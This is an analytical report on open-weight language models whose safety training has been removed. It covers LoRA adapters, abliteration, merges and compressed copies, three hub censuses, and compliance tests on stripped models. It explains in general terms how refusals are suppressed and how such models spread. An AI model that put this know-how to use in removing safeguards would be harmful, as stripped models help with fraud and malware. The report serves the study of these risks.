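# Shared adapters and fine-tunes that remove safety training or instil values: what the evidence shows

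## Adapters, fine-tunes and the sites that share them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds to an input. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI have all published such models. Anyone who downloads one can change its weights and share the altered copy, and the developer cannot undo the change. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

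Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which draws this comparison, puts that model's downloads at over 3 million a month, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies. The company knew this when it released the model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the model to stop refusing, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. OpenAI can still publish a corrected version, but only people who choose to install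 it will get the correction.

The freedom to alter a model is also largely why people want open weights. Researchers can study a model's internals, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. All of them rely on the same techniques as someone removing a model's refusals.

### How a small file changes a large model

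Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the result is as large as the original, and keeping ten customised versions means storing ten complete models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage and has since become the usual method for making adapters. Adapters are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when someone adds them to it.

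A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each step the model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix *W* to get a new list, *h* = *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* exactly as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, while *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank of the adapter, and the person training it picks a small one. Training changes *A* and *B* and nothing else. *B* starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins as an exact match for the original and departs from it only as training proceeds. (In practice a constant also scales the added term.)

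A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, a 4,096 by 16 *B* and a 16 by 4,096 *A*. Each holds 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. In general, a rank-*r* adapter for a *d* by *k* matrix has *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in place of *dk*, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and the adapter about a quarter of a megabyte.

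Multiplying *B* and *A* gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so the adapter can shift every number in *W*, but not independently, because every row of the product is a mixture of the same 16 rows of *A*. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model requires only coordinated shifts like these, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two could be enough even though the full rank was 12,288. Across GPT-3 and three smaller models, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality. The tasks were ordinary, such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries.

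Most of LoRA's savings in training are in memory. A standard training program stores running averages for every weight it adjusts and uses them to guide the next adjustment. With LoRA, it stores them only for *A* and *B*, which cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen model itself, so larger models still need more of it. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models still takes substantial hardware and expertise.

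Adapters also make customised models much easier to share. In one of Hu and colleagues' set-ups, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. A hobbyist can upload a 35-megabyte file over a home connection, and a user who already has the underlying model can swap one adapter for another without downloading the model again.

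### What people upload

To use an adapter, a person also needs the model it was trained on. A full fine-tune is a complete model that runs on its own.

People can also change a model's weights without training, by calculating an edit and writing it directly into the matrices. The best-known such edit is refusal-direction removal, which sharers usually call "abliteration". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of the criminal use of such models, describe the finding behind it, which is that a safety-trained model's refusals depend on one direction in its internal activity. Suppressing that direction leaves the model largely unable to refuse, and tends to cost less than retraining.

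A merge combines the weights of several models, without the data preparation that fine-tuning requires. Someone can merge a model that no longer refuses with a more capable one, hoping to get both properties. A compressed copy is the same model stored at lower numerical precision, for instance with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. It loses some accuracy but fits on an ordinary computer. Compression is not meant to change a model's behaviour, but it lets more people run the model. Hugging Face, the largest hub (a public site for sharing models), suggests that developers upload compressed copies separately for people with limited computing power.

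These categories are hard to tell apart once files reach a hub. Because *BA* has the same shape as *W*, the maker of an adapter can add the two and save the sum, which runs exactly as fast as the original model. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page for beginners, recommends publishing the small adapter by default, and gives the convenience of a single file as the reason to publish the merged version. Sharers often choose the merged version, which the hub shows as a whole model, so a count of files labelled as adapters will miss it.

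The labels also have no category for direct weight edits. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's guide to the page that describes a model, lists four relationships between a derived model and its parent: adapter, merge, quantized (compressed) and finetune. The site infers the relationship or the uploader states it. Many uploaders write no description at all. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on the site and found a model card for about 67% of them.

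Laufer and colleagues also traced family trees of models, which show how far a change to one model can spread. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own. This family appears harmless, but if someone removes the safety training from a model near the top of such a tree, people who later merge, fine-tune or compress that model start from weights that lack the training.

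### Safety training, filters and prompts

A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions of the same type, since both occur in its training text. It has not yet been trained to refuse requests. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to decline harmful requests and keep to the developer's rules.

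Two training methods are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on people's judgements of sample answers, then use its scores to train the first model towards the answers people preferred. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and adjusts the weights directly from the preference data. Both methods leave the tendency to refuse in the same weight matrices as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. There is therefore no separate safety component to lock, and further training can weaken refusals, often with little effort.

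A base model that answers a harmful request differs from a safety-stripped model, whose safety training somebody deliberately removed or weakened. People who share stripped models call them "uncensored". Lin and colleagues use that word for any language model without proper filtering and safeguards, which includes some models that never had safety training. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of researchers who count only deliberately stripped models.

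Companies that host models add protection outside the weights, using separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes back, and block some of it. They can also watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating filters, revoking access and shutting a model down completely among the powers that a developer has over a hosted model but not a downloaded one. Casper and colleagues think it valuable for developers to publish filters alongside open weights, but users can easily switch these off, so any safeguards in the weights may be the only ones left on a private computer. OpenAI accordingly told businesses adopting gpt-oss that some of them would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products.

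Changing weights also differs from jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that a model answers something it would normally refuse, for example by setting up a role-play or putting the request in another language. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, observes that jailbreaks take some expertise to write and that a provider may patch them, whereas a model with altered weights complies by design and anyone can redistribute it. Once one person has altered the weights, everyone who downloads the model can make requests in plain words.

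Closed models share some of the risks of open ones. Prompts can defeat the safety training of either, and some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Researchers have used this service to elicit harmful behaviour, but the company still holds the altered weights and can withdraw them.

### The hubs

Hugging Face is the main hub for language models, and also hosts image models, datasets and small applications. It had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Much of the traffic no longer goes to the companies that train models from scratch. Hugging Face (2026) reports in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share of development fell from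 around 70% to 37%. It attributes a meaningful part of what typical users can run to redistributors, the individuals and small groups whose accounts compress, adapt and repost other people's models.

Civitai specialises in image generation, and adapters are a large part of what its users share. A typical one teaches an image model a drawing style, a character or a face. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) cites Civitai and Hugging Face as sources of a growing supply of ready-made adapters. ModelScope is the platform of Alibaba, a Chinese company that releases its Qwen models both there and on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Sokhansanj adds that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. GitHub is mainly for program code, though people share some models there too. Ollama is a program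 for running downloaded models. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on Hugging Face and reference code on GitHub, and provided instructions for running the models in Ollama.

Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, many of which import models from there to fill out their own catalogues. Commercial services that rent out access to models offer far fewer uncensored ones, so people who want one mostly have to download it. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service of this type.

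### Three uses, and the evidence about them

Three uses of altered weights raise different questions. The first is removing refusals, so that a model answers requests its developer trained it to decline. The second is fine-tuning a model to speak for an ideology, so that it answers political or religious questions from one side. The third is training a model to persuade readers to believe or do something, whatever the cause. One model can serve all three purposes, but success means something different for each. A model can stop refusing without taking on a political slant, or promote an ideology without persuading anyone.

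Hub records supply most of the evidence on how many such models exist and how widely they circulate. These records are large and public, but they depend on what uploaders choose to write. Hugging Face also counts downloads per repository, not per person, so a user who downloads the same model onto a new cloud machine is counted again. Tests of released models provide more direct evidence. Researchers send a model harmful requests and report its compliance rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. In laboratory experiments, researchers alter a model themselves and measure the effort and the result. These experiments show what is possible, but not whether anyone outside the laboratory does it. The most telling measurements of persuasion compare people's opinions before and after they read what a model wrote.

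Evidence about actual use is the most limited, because outsiders can't see how people use a model on a private computer. Lin and colleagues looked for public traces of use in 188 web applications, in open-source projects on GitHub and on three underground forums.

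## How many safety-stripped language models are shared

Nobody has tested every model on Hugging Face for loss of safety training. Lin and colleagues reported that the site hosted over 700,000 language models in June 2024 and assumed that each would take at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, installing them all on one machine would take about thirteen years. Researchers have instead estimated how many models lack safety training from the site's public records, using each model's name, tags, description and listed base model.

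Three censuses of safety-stripped language models have appeared since August 2025. Lin and colleagues published the first, and Sokhansanj followed in October with *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs, an AI security company, extended the count to March 2026. They found less than a third as many original stripped models as Lin and colleagues did, even though they counted later.

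| Census | Records up to | Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 July 2025 | Search terms, then a classifier that uses each model's ancestry | Language models without proper safeguards | 11,598 models |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Keywords | Text models whose records contain a keyword | 8,608 repositories |
| Garcia and colleagues | Early March 2026 | Search terms, then an AI classifier | Models that someone deliberately stripped, and repackaged versions of them | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges |

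### How the researchers found the models

Lin and colleagues first collected 17,104 candidate models. They searched Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work) and for the names of 41 well-known open models, then added models from a directory website and from applications they were studying. Many of the models had thin descriptions or none, so the researchers also built a graph linking each model to the models and training datasets it came from. One model's page, for example, did not mention safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful material, which made the model likely to be uncensored.

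The team then trained a neural network to label the points. Its training examples were 1,218 models that a directory or the uploader had listed as uncensored, 1,218 models whose developers described safety training, and 171 datasets. For each remaining model, the network combined the model's description with those of its neighbours on the graph. It classed 11,598 of the 17,104 candidates as uncensored.

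The team tested the network on labelled examples they had held back. About 99% of the models it classified as uncensored had that label, and it identified about 99% of all the models that did. A keyword search of the descriptions did much worse on the same two measures, scoring 83% and 74% respectively.

However, these scores come from clear-cut cases, since every labelled model was either listed as uncensored or came from an organisation that described its safety work. A base model whose developer makes no safety claims fits neither group, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the network handles base models. The team also sent harmful prompts to 84 of the models it had classed as uncensored, and judged that all 84 were. But at most 48 of them were drawn at random, twelve for each of four ways of making a model, and the rest were parents of models in the draw.

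Sokhansanj searched for safety-stripped models by keyword alone, using a program that checked names, tags and model cards for terms suggesting that someone had removed a model's safeguards. A filter then discarded models that do not write text, such as image generators and speech systems, but kept doubtful cases. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A repository is a model's page and files on the hub, and it usually holds one model. Sokhansanj later tested 20 models but did not check whether anyone had actually removed the safety training from the rest.

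Garcia and colleagues searched with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories and sorted them with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, excluding 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were the originals, copies and merges in the table, plus 178 datasets. They count a model as an original if someone changed its safety behaviour on purpose, and as a copy if it only repackages an existing stripped model.

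This definition is the closest of the three to what most people mean by a safety-stripped model, but GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass and no human checked its labels against the models. The team also did not measure how often those labels were wrong or how many models the search missed. If 5% of the repositories GPT-5 accepted were mislabelled, around 600 entries do not belong in the census.

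### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" broadly enough to include models that nobody stripped of safeguards. Their ten most downloaded entries include seven such models, all released by their original developers. The most downloaded is Mistral 7B, a base model that the French company Mistral released in 2023 without safeguards. The other six are two versions that Mistral itself trained to follow instructions and four older models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

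Seven of the models in Lin and colleagues' census of uncensored models are ordinary releases, and together they had 72.6 million downloads. The paper reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model across the whole census, which implies a total of about 179 million, so these seven account for about 40% of all downloads. The abstract also cites 19 million downloads for a single uncensored model, but that model is Mistral's base model.

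Sokhansanj's count may include models that nobody set out to strip of safety training. Its search terms include "roleplay" and "role-play", and many people train models to play characters in interactive fiction. Such a model may keep all its refusals, or may have lost some as a side effect of training on fiction. Sokhansanj does not report how many of the 8,608 repositories matched only those two words, so readers cannot subtract them from the published total.

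Role-play is also common in Lin and colleagues' census, where the descriptions or tags of 3,446 models (about 30%) point to sexual role-play. Their makers may have deliberately removed refusals to get explicit fiction, but a census that includes these models measures something broader than the supply of models for people who want help with crime.

The totals also depend on whether compressed copies count. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls from 11,598 to about 2,950. Garcia and colleagues, counting eight months later and under a narrower definition, found 4,018 originals and merges. The two counts of different models are therefore much closer than the headline totals are. Both suggest a few thousand models, with an average of two or three compressed copies of each.

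All three censuses can miss models as well as overcount them. Most searches will miss a model if its uploader avoids the usual words and says nothing about its parent models. Lin and colleagues call their total a lower bound for this reason, and because they looked for new models only on Hugging Face. They traced some of those models to other platforms, including 2,473 to OpenCSG and 1,670 to ModelScope, but didn't search those platforms for new ones. None of the censuses covers models shared only outside Hugging Face.

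### What the download counts measure

Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 with no available figure. That is close to the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary model from the same period, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is popular for use on home computers.

The number of people using the downloaded models is unknown. Repeat downloads by the same users inflate the total, but a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj therefore treats downloads as a measure of how much material the site distributes, not how many people use it.

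The safety-stripped models in Lin and colleagues' census had a mean of more than 15,000 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000. A few very popular models raise the mean, and the typical model has far fewer downloads.

### Few of the models are identifiable as adapters

Lin and colleagues used descriptions, tags and configuration files to work out how 98% of the models in their census were made. Compressed copies were the largest group, at 8,647, or about three quarters of the census. Training or fine-tuning produced 1,620 models, merging produced 744 and refusal-direction removal produced 548. The groups overlap slightly.

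Only 562 of the 1,620 trained models have a stated training method. Of these, 358 used LoRA and 134 used QLoRA, a variant that saves memory by training an adapter on top of a compressed model. Together, these two methods account for 88% of the 562. Another 31 models used other techniques that train only a small part of the model, 27 used full fine-tuning, and 12 are listed simply as trained. Lin and colleagues attribute the rarity of the last two methods to the money and time they require.

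LoRA is clearly the usual choice among people who document their training, but the total number of stripped models made with it is less certain. The 492 models known to use LoRA are about 4% of the census. If the other 1,058 trained models followed the same pattern, the total would be closer to 1,400, but people who document their training may differ from those who don't.

People who fine-tune a model with LoRA often merge the adapter into the model and upload the merged version. Others can then publish compressed versions of it, and nothing about the files shows that an adapter was used. The censuses by Sokhansanj and by Garcia and colleagues do not separate adapters from other models, so there is no published count of small adapter files that remove refusals from language models. The evidence suggests that people mostly share complete models instead.

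Most of these models are small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion weights, with roughly 1,750 repositories of that size. The most common storage size is 15.8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good consumer graphics card. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of their entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. At least 53.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data contain files in GGUF, a format designed for running models on ordinary computers.

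### Growth before and after an automated tool

Removing a model's refusal direction used to require some knowledge of the model's internals and the ability to write code to edit them. A free tool released in November 2025 automated the whole process. Garcia and colleagues report that people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

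Uploaders adopted the tool at once. The census includes no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. People who used the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model than those who used fine-tuning. About 49% of the tool's users published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

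The timing is good evidence that the tool increased production, but the tool probably does not account for all of the increase. In early 2026 it produced 54% of the 338 new originals a month. The other 155 or so were made in other or unknown ways, which is still well above the earlier average of 89 a month. Some of those 155 may have been made with the tool but not labelled, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of the technique used. The earlier average also covers almost two years, and monthly output may have been well above 89 by the end of that period.

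New base models are another likely cause of the growth. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of stripped models jumped after major open-weight releases in 2023 and 2024, and that growth slowed in mid-2025, when fewer notable models came out. Garcia and colleagues' monthly averages do not separate the tool's effect from the effect of more new models being released.

Counts that include copies rise less sharply over the same period. Lin and colleagues recorded 42 new models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Garcia and colleagues found between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. The two studies use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it does not show the almost fourfold rise seen in originals. Redistributors were already publishing hundreds of copies a month before the tool existed.

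### A few accounts make most of the copies

Stripped models come from many accounts. Garcia and colleagues count at least 1,055 producers, 61% of which had published exactly one stripped model. The 22 most active producers accounted for 31% of the originals.

Copying is far more concentrated than production. Three redistributors made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest alone made 36%. Its operators describe themselves as a team, use a partly automated process and take requests in public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Only 24% of producers also redistribute. Garcia and colleagues saw no sign of explicit coordination between producers and redistributors, which makes sense because anyone can copy a public model without asking.

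An account can hold a large share of the copies without having a special interest in removing safeguards. One of the three accounts, which belongs to a student, has converted more than 26,000 models of every type, and 364 of them happened to have had their safeguards removed. Another selected models with words such as "uncensored" in their records, so its 936 copies look much more deliberate. That account and its models have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data, but the census total still includes its copies.

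Garcia and colleagues divide copies by originals to calculate that each original is repackaged an average of 2.4 times. The copies are unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each on average, so many other models must have had few copies or none. The overall average may be slightly too high, because the census begins in January 2024 and could include new copies of older models without including the originals.

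Downloads are also concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of all tracked downloads and twenty received 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, but its detailed results refer to five accounts. Garcia and colleagues repeat the 5% and describe the 60.6% as a share of models instead of downloads.

Sokhansanj's finding that compressed models received only 10.1% of downloads is also somewhat doubtful, as is the paper's conclusion that users mostly prefer uncompressed ones. The most active account in the same data received 21.5% of downloads, and it is the largest redistributor of compressed copies in Garcia and colleagues' census. Sokhansanj's method treats a repository as uncompressed unless its records state a precision, so it probably misclassified many compressed copies.

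### More of the source models are Chinese

In Garcia and colleagues' census, the share of new repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. It has since ranged between 43% and 51%, and was 38% over the whole period. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 80% of the Chinese-derived repositories, and Meta's Llama is the largest Western source.

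Sokhansanj found the same trend with a different method. Qwen's share of stripped models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Google's Gemma also rose, from 4.2% to 11.9%, so the change was not only a move from American to Chinese models. Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safety training may be harder to remove, but a general loss of popularity could also have lowered its share.

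Garcia and colleagues think people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, so the trend is not proof that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. Individual producers' choices support this explanation to some extent. One leading producer takes 61% of its source models from Chinese families, but two others use Western ones for 83% and 69% of their output. Neither census compares Qwen's share of stripped models with its share of all modified models, which would be necessary to show that people single out Qwen.

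### Counts from later in 2026

Several simpler counts have appeared since the last census closed. They rely on the labels that uploaders choose.

At the end of May, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a story from the US public broadcaster NPR, reported over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of the automated tool, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In September, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE, 2026), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, gave a lower figure of more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023.

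These numbers can't be read as a trend. NCITE's September figure is lower than the May figure, and the consortium does not explain how it counted. Stokel-Walker's figure covers three labels but is only slightly higher than NPR's figure for one, so the two searches presumably worked differently. None of the reports separates originals from copies. All the figures are also well below the roughly 12,200 models that Garcia and colleagues had found by March, which is to be expected from searches that rely on one or a few labels.

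Both counts are a small share of the models on Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. A count of 6,500 would be about 0.2% of that total, and Garcia and colleagues' count about 0.4%. The share among language models must be higher, because the page also lists image, speech and other models.

The newer counts do agree with the latest census that a growing share of stripped models are made by refusal-direction removal, which involves no training and no adapter. According to WYSU, NCITE found that these models now outnumber those stripped in all other ways. In Lin and colleagues' data from mid-2025, fine-tunes outnumbered them by about three to one (1,620 to 548). Part of the difference may come from how models were counted, because Lin and colleagues put compressed copies in a separate group and NCITE may not have. But the automated tool produced more than half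 of new originals by early 2026, which fits NCITE's finding.

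## What released models do when tested

A label such as "uncensored" is only the uploader's claim about a model. Two of the three censuses also measured compliance rates, the share of harmful requests that models answer. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that 20 modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, against 19.2% for five unmodified models. Lin and colleagues measured 69.29% for models they had classed as uncensored and 23.12% for those classed as censored. The labels are therefore broadly accurate, although uncensored models still refuse, on average, between a fifth and a third of harmful requests.

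Sellers advertise better results than Sokhansanj's test found. Garcia and colleagues ran no compliance tests, but they quote a company that commissioned a stripped model and says the model refuses only 2.2% of requests. A few models in Sokhansanj's test may come close to that rate, but the average is much higher.

### Twenty models and fifty requests

Sokhansanj chose the 20 models from the census records with a script that favoured large and recent models within each family. They have between 14 and 70 billion weights, so the test left out the most common size on Hugging Face, about 8 billion. Fifteen of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names, so the 80.0% mainly reflects refusal-direction removal, which some makers had combined with fine-tuning.

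DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, drafted the 50 requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public sets of harmful requests because people who remove models' safety training may have trained on them, which would have inflated the scores. All but three requests are in plain words, with no attempt at a jailbreak.

Some requests are for help with obvious crimes, such as a script for defrauding elderly people. Others would break the rules of only one country. More than a quarter concern Chinese regulations, and one of these is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Few people outside China would call such a poem harmful, but a model gets the same credit for compliance whether it writes the poem or the fraud script.

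Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, including fraud scripts, rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove models' safety training are not especially interested in bias and choose training data that targets other refusals.

Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. The sixth most compliant model had only about 14 billion weights, and the second most compliant was a compressed copy stored at about 5 bits per weight. The most compliant model, which answered nearly every request in full, was a merge of other models. One of those models was also tested and refused more often than the merge. Several other highly compliant models combined refusal-direction removal with further fine-tuning. Models derived from Meta's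 Llama were among the least compliant.

Compliance also varied among the five unmodified models. One of them, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the output of R1, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Most of the 20 modified models descend from models outside this group of five, so comparing 80.0% with 19.2% does not show how much any one model changed.

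### Why the figure rose from 74.1% to 80.0%

Sokhansanj posted a preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in September 2025, a month before the journal article. The preprint gave compliance rates of 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. Garcia and colleagues cite the preprint, which is why the lower figure still circulates.

Neither version explains the change, but a different scoring method is the likely cause. In the preprint, an open-weight model from DeepSeek judged whether each response complied. For the article, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and compared five candidate AI judges against those labels. The DeepSeek model matched the labels in 89.0% of cases. GPT-5 matched them in 99.7%, and the article uses its verdicts throughout. An 11% error rate can easily move an average by six percentage points.

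The requests may also have changed, since the preprint lists Russia among the places whose laws they touch on and the article does not. The journal published an annotation to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in January 2026, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figure.

The 99.7% agreement shows only that GPT-5 can reproduce the judgement of Sokhansanj, who alone edited the requests, defined the scoring categories and labelled the 300 responses. A second labeller might have classified some vague answers, which the study counts as compliance, as refusals, or the reverse. But no plausible disagreement of that kind would close the 61-point gap.

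### Fine-tunes, edits, merges and copies

Lin and colleagues' test is better for comparing methods because they also tested the original models that the stripped ones were made from. They sent 55 requests to 106 models, 84 classed as uncensored and 22 as censored. The requests, five from each of eleven categories, came from a public test set that draws on AI companies' lists of prohibited uses. They counted a response as compliant if it contained none of 227 phrases typical of refusals, such as a statement that an AI model cannot help. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, also rated the responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

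The uncensored models' harmfulness scores averaged 4.24 when rated by GPT-4o and 4.18 when rated by Llama, compared with 1.94 and 1.76 for the censored models. The team assessed the four methods by comparing the twelve models drawn at random for each method with their source models. The table shows GPT-4o's harmfulness scores.

| Method | Compliance rate | Compliance rate of source models | Harmfulness | Harmfulness of source models |
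|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 77.58% | 20.61% | 4.43 | 1.71 |
| Refusal-direction removal | 68.03% | 12.51% | 4.32 | 1.52 |
| Merging | 65.82% | 62.46% | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Compression | 68.11% | 71.90% | 4.39 | 4.47 |

In the models that people share, fine-tuning raised compliance by 57 points and refusal-direction removal raised it by almost 56, so the two methods had effects of about the same size.

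The fine-tuned models had a compliance rate almost ten points higher, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals more thoroughly. Each group has only twelve models, and the fine-tuned ones started from more compliant sources. The scoring may also favour them. Lin and colleagues took their 227 refusal phrases from scripts that people had used to delete refusals from training data. A model trained on data cleaned with such scripts has had little chance to learn those phrases, and if it refuses in other words, the test counts the refusal as compliance. The two methods are much closer on the harmfulness ratings, which do not depend on the phrases; Llama's ratings averaged 4.40 for both groups.

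Merging and compression changed little because most of the source models in those two groups already lacked working safeguards. A merged model's compliance rate usually falls between those of its source models. For example, one merge complied with 58.18% of the requests, while its source models complied with 85.45% and 47.27%. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge that exceeded the compliance rate of at least one of its source models.

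The compression result matters more for the spread of these models because most of the models the censuses counted were compressed copies. The drop from 71.90% to 68.11% is small enough to be due to chance, so someone who downloads a redistributor's compressed copy can expect it to behave much like the original stripped model.

The uncensored models complied most often with requests for malicious software, at 89.05%. They complied second most often with requests about political campaigning, at 81.43%, while the censored models complied with 22.14% of those requests. GPT-4o rated the uncensored models' political responses 4.61 for harmfulness and the censored models' 2.04.

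Many AI companies forbid the use of their models for political campaigns, but campaigning is usually legal, so a high harmfulness score from an AI judge in this category may partly reflect a breach of company policy. The category also contains only five requests. The result is good evidence that stripped models will write campaign material that other models decline to write, but it does not show whether the material would change a reader's mind.

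### What a compliance rate leaves out

The two studies classify nonsensical responses in opposite ways. A string of repeated words contains no refusal phrase, so Lin and colleagues' method counts it as compliance. Sokhansanj counts it as a refusal, along with empty responses. The choice makes little difference in Sokhansanj's data, because only 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors. Counting all of them as compliance would raise the average compliance rate from 80.0% to about 83%. Lin and colleagues do not report how many nonsensical responses they received.

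Phrase matching can also count a full answer as a refusal. This happens when a model answers the request but adds a warning that the activity is illegal or unethical, and the warning contains a listed phrase.

The figures for adult content suggest that something like this happened. Uncensored models complied with only 39.76% of these requests, their lowest rate for any category, even though sexual role-play is one of the most common purposes of the models in the census. If the other 60% of responses were true refusals, each should have a harmfulness score of about 1, and the average could not exceed about 2.6 even if every remaining response scored 5. GPT-4o's scores averaged 3.79.

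The explanation depends on which responses the judges rated. If they rated every response, many supposed refusals were harmful answers, and the uncensored models' true compliance rate is higher than 69%. If they rated only responses without a refusal phrase, the censored models' low average means that most of their responses counted as compliance were harmless, and their 23% compliance rate is too high. Either way, the real difference between the groups is probably at least as large as the phrase counts show.

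Neither study checked whether the answers work. GPT-4o and Llama rated how harmful the responses looked. Fluent but incorrect instructions can score highly, particularly on technical subjects, where an AI judge may miss the error. A compliance rate of 89% for malicious software therefore means the models wrote something in response to 89% of the requests, but the share that would run is unknown.

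### What stripped models lose in ability

Removing a model's refusals could damage its general abilities, because both depend on the same weights. If the damage were serious, people with difficult technical aims would have to choose between a capable model that refuses and a poor one that complies.

Sokhansanj concludes that they face no such choice, but the evidence is thin, mainly low rates of errors and nonsense. The study did not run general benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming) on the modified models, and a model can write fluent prose even if it has become worse at mathematics. Lin and colleagues ran no general benchmarks either.

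The article also cites laboratory experiments in which researchers removed models' safety training and found little loss on general tests. Those results may not apply to everything on a hub, where the makers range from experienced developers to first-time users of a tool. Some damage is plausible in the worst of these models, but nobody has measured how common it is.

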